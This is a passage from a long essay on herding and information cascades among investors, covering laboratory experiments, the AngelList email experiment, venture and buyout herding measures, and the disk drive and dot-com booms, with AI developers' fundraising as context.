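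Even a small bias changes what the cascade model predicts for start-ups. In the earlier example, a third investor with an unfavourable review followed two who had invested, because the company still had a 53 percent chance of being good. An investor who ignores her own review only when that chance is at least 61 percent would not follow them. If all investors use this threshold and know that the others do, a cascade starts only when the investors on one side outnumber those on the other by three. They then reject 23 percent of good companies instead of 37 percent. Weizsäcker's higher threshold gives the same result.

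This reluctance also weakens both effects of copying on the number of companies. When 100 good and 100 bad start-ups each pitched to ten investors who copied, 124 got at least one backer and 100 filled a round that needed seven. With investors reluctant to copy, 172 get at least one backer and about 73 fill the round. Each investor who trusts herself too much loses a little, but later investors learn more from her decision.

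Hanson suggested in *The Wisdom Of Others* that people are reluctant to copy because it makes them look unsure of their own judgement. If so, concern for reputation can discourage copying as well as encourage it. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager who acts differently from her peers looks worse, but clients in that model can compare her with those peers.

### Professional traders and moving prices

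A correct guess in the urn game pays the same no matter how many people have already made it, but investors who arrive late in a real market usually pay more. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals* (2009), Cipriani and Guarino tested whether people still copy each other when the price moves. They ran a laboratory market and recorded what each trader would do for every private signal she might receive. This let them observe herding directly, because a trader who would follow earlier buyers whether her signal is good or bad is ignoring it.

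In one treatment of Cipriani and Guarino's experiment with financial professionals, the price responded to orders so that nobody had a rational reason to herd. The professionals seldom did, as in earlier experiments with students. Some of them traded against the crowd, which the theory doesn't explain.

The other treatment added uncertainty about whether anything had happened to change the asset's value. Traders who receive a signal know that there is news, but the price-setter doesn't, so the price responds slowly to a run of purchases. A trader can then reasonably think the asset is still cheap despite her own unfavourable signal. Herding became more common in this treatment, though Cipriani and Guarino found less of it than the theory predicted, and trading against the crowd disappeared. In both treatments, some people chose not to trade when the theory said they should, so prices reflected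 less of what they knew.

These results fit the expectation that investors in private companies copy more within a funding round than between rounds, though the comparison is loose because the traders could sell as well as buy.

Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues compared professional traders with students and found that the traders combined their private information better and didn't produce the price bubbles seen in earlier studies of students. They attributed the difference to job experience and to traders' beliefs about how sophisticated their peers are, rather than to greater cognitive ability. Student experiments may therefore exaggerate the errors of professional markets.

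Researchers have also tested language models as investors. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which the models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. In another study it covers, models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their instructions or other input. Neither study took place in a live market.

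### Start-up investors and the names of earlier backers

The best evidence on start-up investors comes from AngelList, an online platform where start-ups seek money from angel investors, individuals who invest their own funds. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) tested whether these investors care most about the founding team, traction (early signs of success such as sales and users), or who has already invested. They included existing investors partly because relying on earlier backers could start an information cascade. Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer, and the company ran the test to improve its emails.

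AngelList regularly emailed investors about selected start-ups. An email showed a category of information only if it was impressive enough, for example if a founder had studied at Stanford or worked at Google, so readers took a missing category to mean there was nothing notable to report. For eight weeks in the summer of 2013, the researchers randomly left out categories that were impressive enough to show. According to their 2014 working paper, they sent 16,981 emails about 21 start-ups to 4,494 investors. Recipients opened about half of the emails and clicked through to the company's profile in 16.5 percent of those.

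The table shows how many percentage points each category added to the click rate. The last column covers only the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, with nothing left out.

| Information shown | Randomised emails | Ordinary emails only |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Traction | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Current investors | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In the randomised emails, only information about the team had a statistically significant effect, raising the click rate by about 13 percent. Investors who had never made an investment, about 18 percent of the sample, responded to all three categories of information, while more experienced investors responded only to the team. Bernstein and colleagues thought that experienced investors might know that the other two categories matter less, or that novices might sensibly rely on outside signals because they are less sure of their own judgement.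 The second explanation fits the cascade model, in which people with weaker private information copy more.

The difference between the two columns shows why random assignment matters. A good idea tends to attract good founders, customers and investors, so a start-up with traction to show probably has other strengths too. Without randomisation, the researchers would have estimated the effect of traction at more than twice its actual size. Market data have the same problem. If companies backed by well-known investors later raise more money, other investors may have copied the well-known ones, or the companies may have been better to begin with.

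However, the experiment doesn't show that start-up investors ignore one another. An effect of 2.2 points was significant and one of 1.6 wasn't, which implies a standard error of about one point for each category. The true effect of a notable investor could be from slightly negative to about 3 points, so it might be as large as the team's. Every email also said how much money the company had already raised, so recipients always had some evidence of other people's choices, and only the investors' identity varied.

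The researchers also couldn't measure what made people invest, because an investor who clicked saw the whole profile, including any information missing from her email. About 3 percent of clicks led to a recorded investment, or some 40 investments in total, and AngelList believed that investors reported only about half of theirs. In *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman 2015), Bernstein said that they were studying "the initial filtering process", in which an investor cuts perhaps 1,000 business plans a year to 50 meetings and then two investments.

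Copying may matter more at the end of that process, since an investor may read about a company that has no famous backer but wait for one before she invests. According to IMD's *How startups can lure a lead investor*, founders often complain that investors who have promised money won't commit until somebody agrees to lead the round. These complaints can't show whether investors are copying the lead's judgement or just want someone else to do the negotiating.

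### Newer field experiments

Later experiments have come closer to real investment decisions, but they have mostly varied something other than who else invested. *Asking Better Questions* (2024) covers 1,871 decisions that put $320,000 into 16 start-ups. It tested whether changing the questions an investment organisation asks would reduce female founders' disadvantage. *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship* is a randomised experiment on venture capitalists and angels about founders' gender and race. *Asking Better Questions* does show that researchers can randomise part of the process and measure the effect on real investments, whereas the AngelList researchers could measure the effect of their emails only on clicks.

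In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues did vary information about investors, but they showed it to job seekers. AngelList's recruitment site randomly showed them whether a start-up had a top-tier investor, had recently raised money, or both. The same start-up attracted significantly more interest when job seekers saw that it had a top-tier investor, especially if it was at an early stage. News of recent funding made no difference.

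If a famous backer makes it easier to hire good engineers, a company becomes more valuable after that backer invests. A second investor who follows is then responding to a real improvement, even if she learns nothing from the first investor's judgement. This makes any market pattern in which investors follow famous firms harder to interpret. The hiring effect could be large for an AI developer, whose prospects depend heavily on a small number of researchers.

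### From seed rounds to billion-dollar rounds

The median company in the AngelList experiment wanted to raise $1.3 million, about one hundred-thousandth of what Anthropic has raised. Investors in a company that young have little to judge except its founders. Bernstein and colleagues cited research on 50 venture-backed companies whose lines of business stayed stable until they went public, while their managers often changed, which suggests that the team matters less later on. Investors in a large developer can also examine its revenue and published models. The result may apply better to new AI labs, which raise large sums before they have much of a product, although their investors are not angels spending their own money.

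That last difference limits what these experiments can show about reputational herding. A student who guesses the wrong urn loses $2 and doesn't have to explain the mistake to anyone, and an angel investor doesn't have to explain her losses to anyone either. A fund manager who must explain to pension funds why she missed OpenAI has a motive to copy that neither of them has. Large stakes also have the opposite effect, since an investor with $1 billion at risk can pay for a thorough technical review and so needs other people's opinions less. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

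The laboratory sequences were also short. A cascade has little time to break among six students, whereas roughly 300 investors have bought into Anthropic over several years, as new public information kept arriving. Players in the standard urn game also see every earlier decision, while founders seldom disclose refusals. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, designed a game closer to fundraising, in which players see how many people before them invested but not how many declined, and don't know their own place in line.

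None of these games includes financing risk, because no player's payoff depends on whether later players put in more money. The students also guessed about a single urn, and the angels looked at one company per email, so the results are some evidence about copying a bet on a company but almost none about copying a bet on a field. A researcher could test whether investors copy a belief about scale by showing them different figures for rivals' spending and asking how much they think a newcomer must raise.

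## What venture capital records show about herding

Unlike the experiments, records of real investments involve clients who will question a fund manager's choices and companies that will need more money later. The records rarely show investors' private opinions, so researchers look for choices that coincide more often than chance would explain, then try to work out why.

### A measure from the stock market

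The most popular measure comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, who studied 341 managers of American pension money between 1985 and 1989. For each share and each quarter, they counted the managers who increased their holding (B) and those who reduced it (S), and calculated

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

p is the proportion of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter, across all shares. If 60 percent of all trades were purchases, a share with 60 percent buyers shows no herding. The vertical bars turn a negative difference into a positive one, so a rush to sell counts as much as a rush to buy. AF, the adjustment factor, is the average gap between B / (B + S) and p that chance alone would produce. Ten people tossing fair coins seldom get exactly five heads, and that shouldn't count as herding.

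Suppose half of all trades are purchases and ten managers trade a particular share, seven of them buying. The gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Ten managers deciding independently would produce an average gap of 0.123, and subtracting that from 0.2 gives an H of 0.077. If 100 managers trade the share and 70 buy, the gap is still 0.2, but independent decisions would produce an average gap of only 0.04, so H is 0.16.

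The average herding measure for the pension managers was 0.027. If half of all trades are purchases, about 53 percent of managers traded a typical share in one direction and 47 percent in the other, which is weak herding. The measure was higher for the smallest companies (0.061) than for the largest (0.016). Lakonishok and colleagues suggested that managers pay more attention to one another when there is less public information about a company. Start-ups publish even less than small listed companies, which is a reason to expect more herding in venture capital.

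Lakonishok and colleagues also tested whether managers herd into industries. If managers were excited about computers, one might buy IBM, another Apple and a third Compaq, and a share-by-share count would miss the pattern. They repeated the calculation treating each of 54 industries as a single share. The average was 0.013, half the figure for individual shares, so these managers herded very little into individual companies and even less into industries.

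### Why shared news can look like copying

The formula doesn't show why managers end up on the same side. If a scientific result persuades seven of ten investors to buy, each after reading it alone, H is 0.077, the same as if two had decided to buy and five had followed them. The first case is the spurious herding that Bikhchandani and Sharma described.

Jurkatis (2022), in *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (the letters are the initials of the measure's three inventors), showed how large this error can be. He simulated investors who traded 100 shares and made every decision independently. The shares differed only in how likely any investor was to buy them, as if some companies had better news than others. H still averaged 0.026 when ten investors traded each share and 0.056 when 100 did. The first figure is almost the same as the 0.027 for pension managers. The match may be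 a coincidence, because the simulated figure depends on how much the news varies between companies, but shared news could easily produce everything that Lakonishok and colleagues found.

The measure can also miss copying when only some investors copy. The adjustment factor subtracts the chance variation of the whole group, although only the independent investors produce any. In Jurkatis's simulations, this made H understate herding by 20 to 100 percent. The error depends on how many investors are active, so a difference in H between a busy industry and a quiet one partly reflects the number of investors in each. A regression that looks for the causes of herding may likewise pick up the causes of high investor numbers instead.

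### Crowded industries in China

Venture investors rarely sell before a company lists or finds a buyer, so a ratio of buyers to sellers is of little use for measuring their herding. Zhang, Yang, Li and Khan (2021), in *Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market*, adapted the measure to Chinese data for 2001 to 2017. They had in mind cases like ofo, whose rapid rise drew many investors into bike-sharing. A string of bankruptcies followed, and impounded bicycles piled up.

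Their measure uses the rate at which an industry gains new deals. Write g for the number of venture investments in an industry in one quarter, divided by the number it had accumulated, and m for the average of g across all industries in that quarter. Then

HM = |g − m| − A

where A is an adjustment meant to play the part of AF. Across 416 combinations of industry and quarter, HM averaged 0.205. A statistical test against zero gave a t-statistic of 84, where 2 is usually enough, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that herding exists in Chinese venture capital.

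This conclusion doesn't follow, because of how they calculated A. Lakonishok and colleagues subtracted the gap that chance would produce, but Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average gap in their own data minus 1.96 standard deviations. Their published results imply an average gap of about 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so A is roughly 0.04 − 0.22, or −0.18. Subtracting a negative A raises every score, so an industry that grew at exactly the average rate, with no sign of herding, would score about 0.18. No industry could have scored near zero, so the test was certain to succeed. The lowest score in the sample was 0.169.

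Zhang and colleagues also tried the plain average gap as the adjustment. They didn't report the mean for this version, but the constant in their regression fell from 0.279 to 0.063, a drop slightly larger than the original mean of 0.205. Average measured herding is then about zero, as it must be when the average gap is subtracted from every gap. Neither version compares the data with what chance would produce, so the study can show which industries drew unusual amounts of investment relative to others, but not whether Chinese investors herd.

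That ranking is still useful because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them. Zhang and colleagues looked at 1,665 exits, in which an investor gave up a holding, and found that investments in industries with higher scores were less likely to end in a stock market listing or an acquisition. The coefficient was −7.4 with their preferred adjustment and −7.5 with the plain average. About 59 percent of the exits were listings or acquisitions, and a rise of one standard deviation in HM (0.05) would reduce that to about 50 percent.

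Zhang and colleagues offered two explanations for the worse exits. Late investors may have imitated early ones without doing enough research, or too many investors may have been sharing a fixed pool of returns. The second explanation does not require copying, since firms that judge independently can also back more companies than a market has room for.

Their evidence on the causes of herding has a similar problem. Scores were higher in industries where less money had accumulated. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of intentional copying, reasoning that investors know less about small industries and so rely more on each other. But the denominator of g is the accumulated number of deals, so two new deals are growth of 50 percent in an industry that has had four and 0.2 percent in one that has had a thousand. Small industries will therefore stray further from the average whatever investors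 are thinking. The relationship was weaker where more stock analysts covered an industry, which fits their explanation, though analysts also tend to cover larger industries.

Scores also rose with the industry's Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of listed companies with the cost of their assets. This looks more like a shared response to public news than copying, and Zhang and colleagues classed it as unintentional. The effect was small, as a rise of one standard deviation in Q went with a rise of about a tenth of a standard deviation in HM.

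### Buyout funds that follow the largest

Buyout funds buy control of established companies, often with borrowed money. They must raise new money every few years from the same kinds of clients as venture funds, so their managers have similar reasons to worry about looking worse than their peers. Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher (2020), in *Herd behaviour in buyout investments*, studied 878 of these funds, which had invested in 14,992 companies.

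The study compared each fund with the largest quarter of funds that started in the same year. The percentage of a fund's portfolio in each industry changes as the fund buys companies. The measure is the cosine of the angle between a fund's changes and those of the large funds. It is 1 if the changes are in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are in opposite directions.

Suppose the large funds move five percentage points of their portfolios from retail to software. A small fund that moves ten points from retail to software scores 1, because only the direction matters. If it moves the ten points from retail to health care instead, it scores 0.5, because it has left the same industry but entered a different one. Buchner and colleagues calculated this score for moves made in the same quarter as the large funds' moves and for moves made a year later.

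The averages were 0.042 for simultaneous moves and 0.010 for delayed ones. Both are close to zero, so the typical fund hardly followed the large funds. But individual funds ranged from about −0.8 to almost 0.8 for simultaneous moves, and firms that followed the large funds with one fund tended to do so again with their next.

Funds that herded more earned higher returns. After controls for a fund's size and experience, a one-standard-deviation increase in simultaneous herding was associated with an annual return 2.8 percentage points higher, and the same increase in delayed herding was associated with a return 4.7 points higher. The returns of funds that herded more also varied less from one company to another. Buchner and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of skill or private information, because if copying the largest funds were easy, everyone would do it.

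The simple correlation between delayed herding and returns was only 0.016, so the gain seems to appear only when the analysis compares funds that started in the same year. The effects also shrank but remained when Buchner and colleagues removed the large funds from the sample. A fund that bought into software a year after the largest funds may have been reacting more slowly to the same industry reports rather than copying those funds.

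More surprisingly, Buchner and colleagues found that herding was stronger in cold markets, when less money was flowing into buyout funds and fewer companies were listing. They suggested that managers avoid distinctive strategies when money is scarce because they will soon have to compete for new commitments from clients. This fits the idea of reputational herding, though the records cover only portfolios, not managers' motives. If venture firms behaved the same way, investors in AI would copy the leading firms most closely after a boom ended, when a smaller developer would most need an investor willing to differ.

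Herding went with worse exits in the Chinese study and higher returns in the buyout study, but the two studies measured herding differently. The Chinese score describes how unusual an industry's growth was, and is the same for every investor in that industry. The buyout score describes how closely one fund moved with the leaders. A fund can follow the leaders into an industry that few others have entered, and pay less for companies in a cold market than in a hot one.

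### Experienced investors and public signals

In a 2008 article, *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein studied American venture investments between 1975 and 1998. They found that when stock market signals for an industry improved, the firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most. Firms with little experience, and firms with experience in other industries, reacted less. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if investors copied others because they knew less, since the least informed would then follow the most. The extra investments were not significantly less successful than the others.

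This is probably the best evidence against treating every rush of venture money as herding. Specialists have the least need to learn from other people's choices, and they had good reason to invest when the stock market put a higher value on the kind of company they understood. The finding doesn't rule out copying among the specialists, who may watch one another closely and have reputations to protect. The data also end before the internet bubble burst.

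The Chinese study suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues found that public signals had a significant effect in industries where most firms had few past successful listings, but not where reputable firms were concentrated. They took this as a sign that reputable managers copy to protect their careers. But they split 416 observations into two groups and didn't test whether the two effects differed. They also measured a firm's general record, while Gompers and his co-authors measured experience in the particular industry. The American result seems more reliable.

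### What hot markets do to prices and to the choice of companies

Money can also crowd into venture capital because institutions have committed more to the funds. In their 2000 article *Money Chasing Deals?*, Gompers and Lerner found that when inflows to venture funds doubled, the valuations of the companies those funds backed rose by 7 to 21 percent, after allowing for the companies' characteristics and stock market prices. The higher valuations weren't followed by greater success. Gompers and Lerner concluded that more money was competing for a limited number of good companies.

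Higher valuations reduce the number of companies that investors can fund only if founders respond by raising more money. If a founder still raises $10 million but sells 18 percent of her company instead of 20, investors have as much money left for her rivals as before.

Chahine and Daher (2025), in *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, studied funding rounds of private American companies from 1980 to 2018. They found that the larger the biggest round raised by any similar company in the previous year, the more a company raised. The effect was stronger in hot markets. It was also stronger when the two companies shared directors or venture investors, who could tell founders what the other company had negotiated, although simply observing the other company's round appeared to matter more.

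This is evidence of people copying a belief about scale, which in the formula N = K / F would raise F, the amount each company takes out of the common supply. Chahine and Daher described founders as learning from the largest round and using it as an anchor, a starting figure that pulls the negotiation towards it. Investors also have to agree to the figure, so both sides may be using the same anchor. Shared news could explain the effect here too, because a discovery that makes a whole industry more promising would enlarge the biggest round one year and the other rounds the next. The effect held for companies raising money for the first time and in samples matched on other characteristics, but matched companies in the same industry would be affected by the same news.

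Hot markets also change what kinds of company get funded. In a 2013 article, *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups that received their first venture money in a hot market were less likely to go public than those first funded in quieter times. The hot-market start-ups that did go public had higher valuations, more patents and more citations to their patents. This was true even of companies backed by the most experienced investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money encourages investors to try riskier and more novel ideas, as their model of financing risk implies.

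Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether an investment ended in a listing or an acquisition, so a small sale counted as much as an enormous listing. This weakens the case that the Chinese investments were bad. If investors in a crowded industry were making riskier bets, more of those bets would fail but the successes would be larger, and a yes-or-no measure would show the extra failures but not the larger successes. Zhang and colleagues explained that they did not use returns because too much of that data was missing.

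The returns that venture firms report before they exit their investments can also mislead. Gompers and Lerner noted that firms tend to value a company very conservatively until it goes public or is acquired. Reported returns therefore look too low in cold markets, when few companies go public, and too high in hot ones. Anyone who uses these figures to decide whether to enter the field will be most encouraged when the market is already crowded.

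### Paying for a famous name and deciding by committee

If later investors follow famous ones, a famous backer is worth more to a founder than the money it brings. David Hsu tested this in a 2004 article, *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, by studying start-ups with offers from several venture firms at once. Comparing offers made to the same company at the same time avoids the usual problem that better firms back better companies. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable firm, and such firms bought their shares at a discount of 10 to 14 percent. A founder might turn down a valuation of $10 million from an ordinary firm and accept about $8.8 million from a famous one.

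Founders evidently expect something in return for the discount. Some of it may be imitation by later investors, but it may also be advice, introductions to customers or easier hiring, as in the AngelList experiment with job seekers. Hsu's data can't separate these benefits, but they do show that a backer's reputation affects who gets to invest in a company and at what price, which no industry-level measure could show.

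A venture firm's decision also depends on its voting rules. *Catching Outliers*, a working paper by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, reports that major venture firms will make an early investment if one partner champions the company, but want something closer to a majority for later investments. The firms say they use the early rule because the best start-ups often divide opinion, and a committee that needs agreement will miss them.

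In the cascade example, each investor's review was favourable for 60 percent of good companies and 40 percent of bad ones. If five partners review companies independently and one supporter is enough, the firm will back 99 percent of the good companies and 92 percent of the bad ones. Under a majority rule, it would back 68 percent of the good and 32 percent of the bad. The single-champion rule would be a poor one if a good company were worth only twice its price. It makes sense when a few investments return a hundred times their cost, because missing one of those costs more than backing many failures. Partners presumably champion only companies they feel strongly about, so actual firms are far more selective than in this example.

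A champion rule protects a company from a rejection cascade inside the venture capital firm, because partners who voice doubts first can't outvote one who likes the company. More companies should get their first money as a result. The consensus rule used in later rounds has the opposite effect, because a company funded on one partner's enthusiasm must then convince people who never shared it. The number of frontier developers depends mostly on these later rounds, when a company needs billions. Malenko and colleagues' distinction between early and late investments is harder to apply to a young AI lab that wants a billion dollars in its first round, because investors must commit as much as in a late round with only the evidence available in an early one.

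### Industries and individual companies

Most of this evidence concerns crowding into industries. Zhang and colleagues studied industries because a start-up sells shares too rarely, and to too few buyers, for a count of buyers to mean much, and they said they lacked the data to study individual firms. Buchner and colleagues also studied industries, but they excluded venture funds. Venture funds already invest mostly in high technology, and their agreements with limited partners restrict which industries they can enter, so a change in industry weights would reveal little about their choices.

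The categories are also broad. In the Chinese data, "internet and related services" accounted for 33 percent of all venture deals in 2017, and software and information technology services for another 17 percent. Categories this broad would probably put OpenAI, Anthropic and a maker of photo-editing apps in the same industry. That industry's herding score could be the same whether every investor in the country bought shares in one AI developer or each backed a different one.

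Among the studies that look at companies, Hsu observed founders choosing among investors, and Chahine and Daher observed the amounts companies raised, but neither observed an investor deciding whether to follow another into the same company. A direct test would need a list of every investor who considered a company, in order, including those who declined. Funding databases list only those who invested. Investors' early refusals to fund Anthropic became public because one of its investors talked about them years later.

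## Two earlier industries: disk drives and internet start-ups

An industry's history can't identify the investors who declined either, but it does show how many companies a rush of money created and how many lasted. Researchers have drawn nearly opposite lessons from two American booms. In the early 1980s, investors backed more computer disk drive makers than the market could support. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, investors in the late 1990s put too much money into too few internet companies.

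### Forty-three makers of disk drives

Disk drives were once complex, expensive machines used mostly with mainframe computers. As their cost fell, smaller computers began to need them too. Sales to computer manufacturers were $27 million in 1978. In 1979 analysts forecast that these sales would reach $700 million by 1983, and a year later they raised the forecast to $1.1 billion. Gompers and Lerner put the 1983 figure at $1.3 billion, which means that sales had more than doubled every year on average.

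Investors who bet on growing demand for drives were right, but many of them lost money anyway. In *Capital market myopia*, Sahlman and Stevenson (1985) tried to explain why by studying makers of the Winchester drive, a sealed design. According to Novel Investor, an investment blog, 43 such makers received venture capital between 1977 and 1984. The stock market valued the twelve that had listed at $5.4 billion in mid-1983 and $1.5 billion at the end of 1984. Gompers and Lerner counted only 19 venture-backed makers in the early 1980s, and dated two-thirds of the investments to 1982 and 1983, when the shares of computer hardware companies were soaring.

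At the peak, the twelve listed companies together earned about $100 million a year, a quarter of it interest on their cash. Their shares sold for 54 times earnings, or 72 times earnings excluding that interest.

Sahlman and Stevenson argued that each investment looked sensible by itself but that together they were bound to end badly. Suppose the backers of each of the 43 makers planned on winning a tenth of the 1983 market. That share would bring in $130 million, enough for a good business, and an able team could reasonably aim for it. But the 43 plans add up to $5.6 billion of sales in a market of $1.3 billion. An investor who checks only one plan, however carefully, will miss this. Sahlman and Stevenson made a similar comparison for share prices. Using the forecasts of the time, they generously valued the whole industry at $5 billion, which was less than the combined stock market value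 of twelve companies.

This argument doesn't require investors to copy one another. Each could have read the same forecasts and made the same mistake independently, which would be spurious herding. But Sahlman and Stevenson blamed the prices largely on the "greater fool theory", the belief that somebody else will soon pay even more. An investor who buys for that reason is anticipating other people's choices, which counts as herding. They also argued that investors could have seen the problem from figures available before prices fell, so a lack of information can't have been the cause.

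The crowd also made drives more expensive to develop, because each new maker needed a feature or technology that set it apart, and the others had to match it. Gompers and Lerner described similar costs in other crowded fields, such as duplicated research, bidding wars for engineers and lawsuits over stolen ideas. They also estimated how much patenting resulted from each dollar of venture capital in 20 manufacturing industries between 1965 and 1992. The effect was about 15 percent smaller in the industries and years with the heaviest inflows, so overcrowding apparently wasted some of the money but not most of it.

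When share prices fell, investors stopped supporting many of the drive makers that hadn't yet gone public, and for a while venture firms were very reluctant to fund any computer hardware. A company with a better drive than its rivals could have lost its funding when they did.

### The disk drive industry after the crash

The number of disk drive makers kept growing for a time after share prices had fallen. It peaked at more than 90 in 1985 and dropped below 20 by the end of the century, according to *1996*, a Computer History Museum page on the history of storage. That count covers all makers, including those without venture capital. IBM employees who left to start their own companies accounted for much of the growth.

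Sahlman and Stevenson had worried that the boom would harm American industry as well as investors. Fifteen years later, *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000) found that only a handful of the start-ups had survived, but that these American companies, together with IBM, dominated the world market. The boom had apparently been good for the industry, although most of the investors did badly.

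It is harder to tell whether the boom made the industry strong. *Arrested development* (Chesbrough, 1999) compares American, Japanese and European disk drive makers from 1973 to 1996. American start-ups thrived and often displaced the established American leaders, while Japanese start-ups did poorly and the leading Japanese companies kept their positions. The technology was the same everywhere, so it alone can't explain the difference. Easy venture capital is an obvious possible explanation, but the countries differed in many other ways, and the established Japanese companies kept their positions without a boom.

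Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* explains why start-ups had a chance. The leading makers concentrated on what their biggest customers wanted and ignored new groups of customers who wanted something different, such as a smaller drive. Newcomers repeatedly served these customers first, improved their drives quickly, and then took the established markets as well. Quantum was one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives, but it almost completely missed the 5.25-inch generation and recovered only by starting again with 3.5-inch drives. Seagate was a leader in 5.25-inch drives for personal computers, but by 1993 it had fallen to a weak third place in drives for those computers, behind Quantum and Conner Peripherals, the pioneers of the 3.5-inch drive.

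Many entrants are useful in an industry like this because nobody knows in advance which of them has found the next group of customers. A venture capitalist in 1983 would have found it hard to pick the few survivors, and backing only the leaders would have meant backing several companies that the next generation of drives ruined.

### How a belief in scale spreads among investors

Bygrave and colleagues saw striking parallels between the disk drive makers and the internet companies whose shares were collapsing as they wrote. Goldfarb and colleagues gave a different account, in which the Get Big Fast strategy spread among investors. This was the idea that an internet company should spend heavily to win customers before its rivals did, because the largest early company would keep the market.

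The idea came from economists, who had argued that an early lead can be hard to overturn if a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Business magazines dropped most of the conditions that economists had attached. In November 1999 a venture capitalist, Timothy Halley, told *Business Week* that being number one in a market was great and number two pretty good, but "number three is why bother". The founder of the gift retailer Red Envelope recalled in Prof G Media that investors valued his company at four times its revenue while it was losing $20 million a year. Most profitable specialty retailers were worth about as much as their annual revenue.

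In Goldfarb and colleagues' 2007 model, venture firms decide one after another. Each examines one business opportunity, which may suit a large company, suit a small company or not be worth a start-up. The firm gets a private signal about which of these is true, then funds a large start-up, funds a small one or buys bonds. A start-up pays off only if its size suits the opportunity. In their worked example, a successful start-up earns a profit of ten times the stake, bonds earn three times the stake, and a start-up of the wrong size loses everything.

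Nobody knows which of three kinds of opportunity the internet mostly offers. Two-thirds of opportunities are of the most common kind, and a sixth are of each of the other two. Signals are right half the time, and each of the two wrong signals occurs a quarter of the time. Other venture firms see the size of every project immediately, but they never see the signal behind it, and they learn whether the project succeeded only six turns later.

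In the example, everyone starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the internet mostly offers large opportunities, and a 25 percent chance of each alternative. These odds represent the enthusiasm in the business press. The first firm funds a large project unless its signal favours a small one. Even after a signal that the opportunity is worthless, there is still a 32 percent chance that it suits a large company, and that chance of ten times the stake is slightly better than a certain return of three times the stake.

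Now suppose the first five firms all fund large projects, and the sixth has a signal in favour of a small one. Taking the earlier choices into account, the sixth firm puts the chance that its opportunity is large at 38 percent and the chance that it is small at 36 percent. So it funds a large project, as it would have with any other signal. This starts an informational cascade in which later firms also fund large projects until results arrive.

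Five large projects in a row are weak evidence that the internet mostly offers large opportunities, raising that belief only from 50 to 59 percent. If the internet mostly offers small opportunities, the first five firms will still all choose large projects about 7 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent if it mostly offers large ones. When results take longer to arrive, there is more time for other sequences of choices to end in the same mistake.

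The mistake becomes more likely if a successful large company is worth more than a successful small one. When Goldfarb and colleagues raised the profit on large projects from ten times the stake to as much as fourteen, fewer signals favouring those projects were needed to start a cascade.

### Why the cascade ends in a crash

In the model, venture firms switch to small projects after the large ones fail, but by then the firms' own investors are about to withdraw their money.

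These outside investors can see that their money went into a start-up but not whether it was large or small, and they learn its result a turn later than the venture firms do. In the example, a venture firm keeps two-ninths of any profit and bears none of the losses, so it prefers a start-up to bonds whenever the chance of success is above 30 percent. Outside investors end up with about 8.8 times their stake if the start-up succeeds, nothing if it fails, and four times their stake if they buy bonds themselves, so they prefer the start-up only when its chance of success is above about 46 percent. Between 30 and about 46 percent, the venture firm wants to invest in the start-up but its investors would prefer bonds.

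In turn seven of the example, the venture firms learn that the first large project has failed. This one failure ends the cascade, and the firms start using their own signals again. After four failures and three signals in favour of small projects, a new cascade begins in which everybody funds small ones. These small projects will succeed, but the outside investors don't know about the change. They see four failures in a row and know that the venture firms are too willing to take risks, so in turn eleven the investors stop supplying money. They return only in turn fourteen, when the first small project pays off.

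Goldfarb and colleagues didn't think limited partners fit this description well, since pension funds and endowments are sophisticated enough to ask a venture firm what it is buying. The people who buy shares when a start-up goes public are a better match. But by then those buyers would know how earlier start-ups had turned out, which the model doesn't allow. Goldfarb and colleagues regarded this as its main weakness.

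The history of internet start-ups broadly fits a pattern of investor herding. In the Christmas season of 1998, online shops were judged on revenue and customer numbers, and they did well. By Christmas 1999 revenue had doubled or trebled, and analysts began to ask where the profits were. Share prices peaked in March 2000. New commitments to internet-focused venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The quarterly number of venture-backed internet companies going public fell from 44 to none.

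The data don't fit one prediction, that if venture firms learned first, they would have moved to smaller investments before share prices collapsed. The average investment in an internet company kept rising until the summer of 2000, after the fall had begun. Deals take months to negotiate, which may explain some of the delay, but these averages show no sign that venture firms changed their minds early.

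### Too few internet companies?

A belief in Get Big Fast could reduce the number of companies in several ways. Founders who think that the first large company will win don't start a competitor. Large companies bid up programmers' pay, so small companies that would have been profitable no longer are. After the crash, founders with modest plans can't raise money, even though venture firms now prefer such plans.

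Goldfarb and colleagues cited Webvan, a grocery delivery company that spent about $1 billion, entered many cities and failed. Without the belief in scale, they suggested, investors might have funded many small grocery companies that tried different methods in different cities. FreshDirect was closer to this local approach. According to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, it stayed in New York and took its time redesigning how groceries reach customers.

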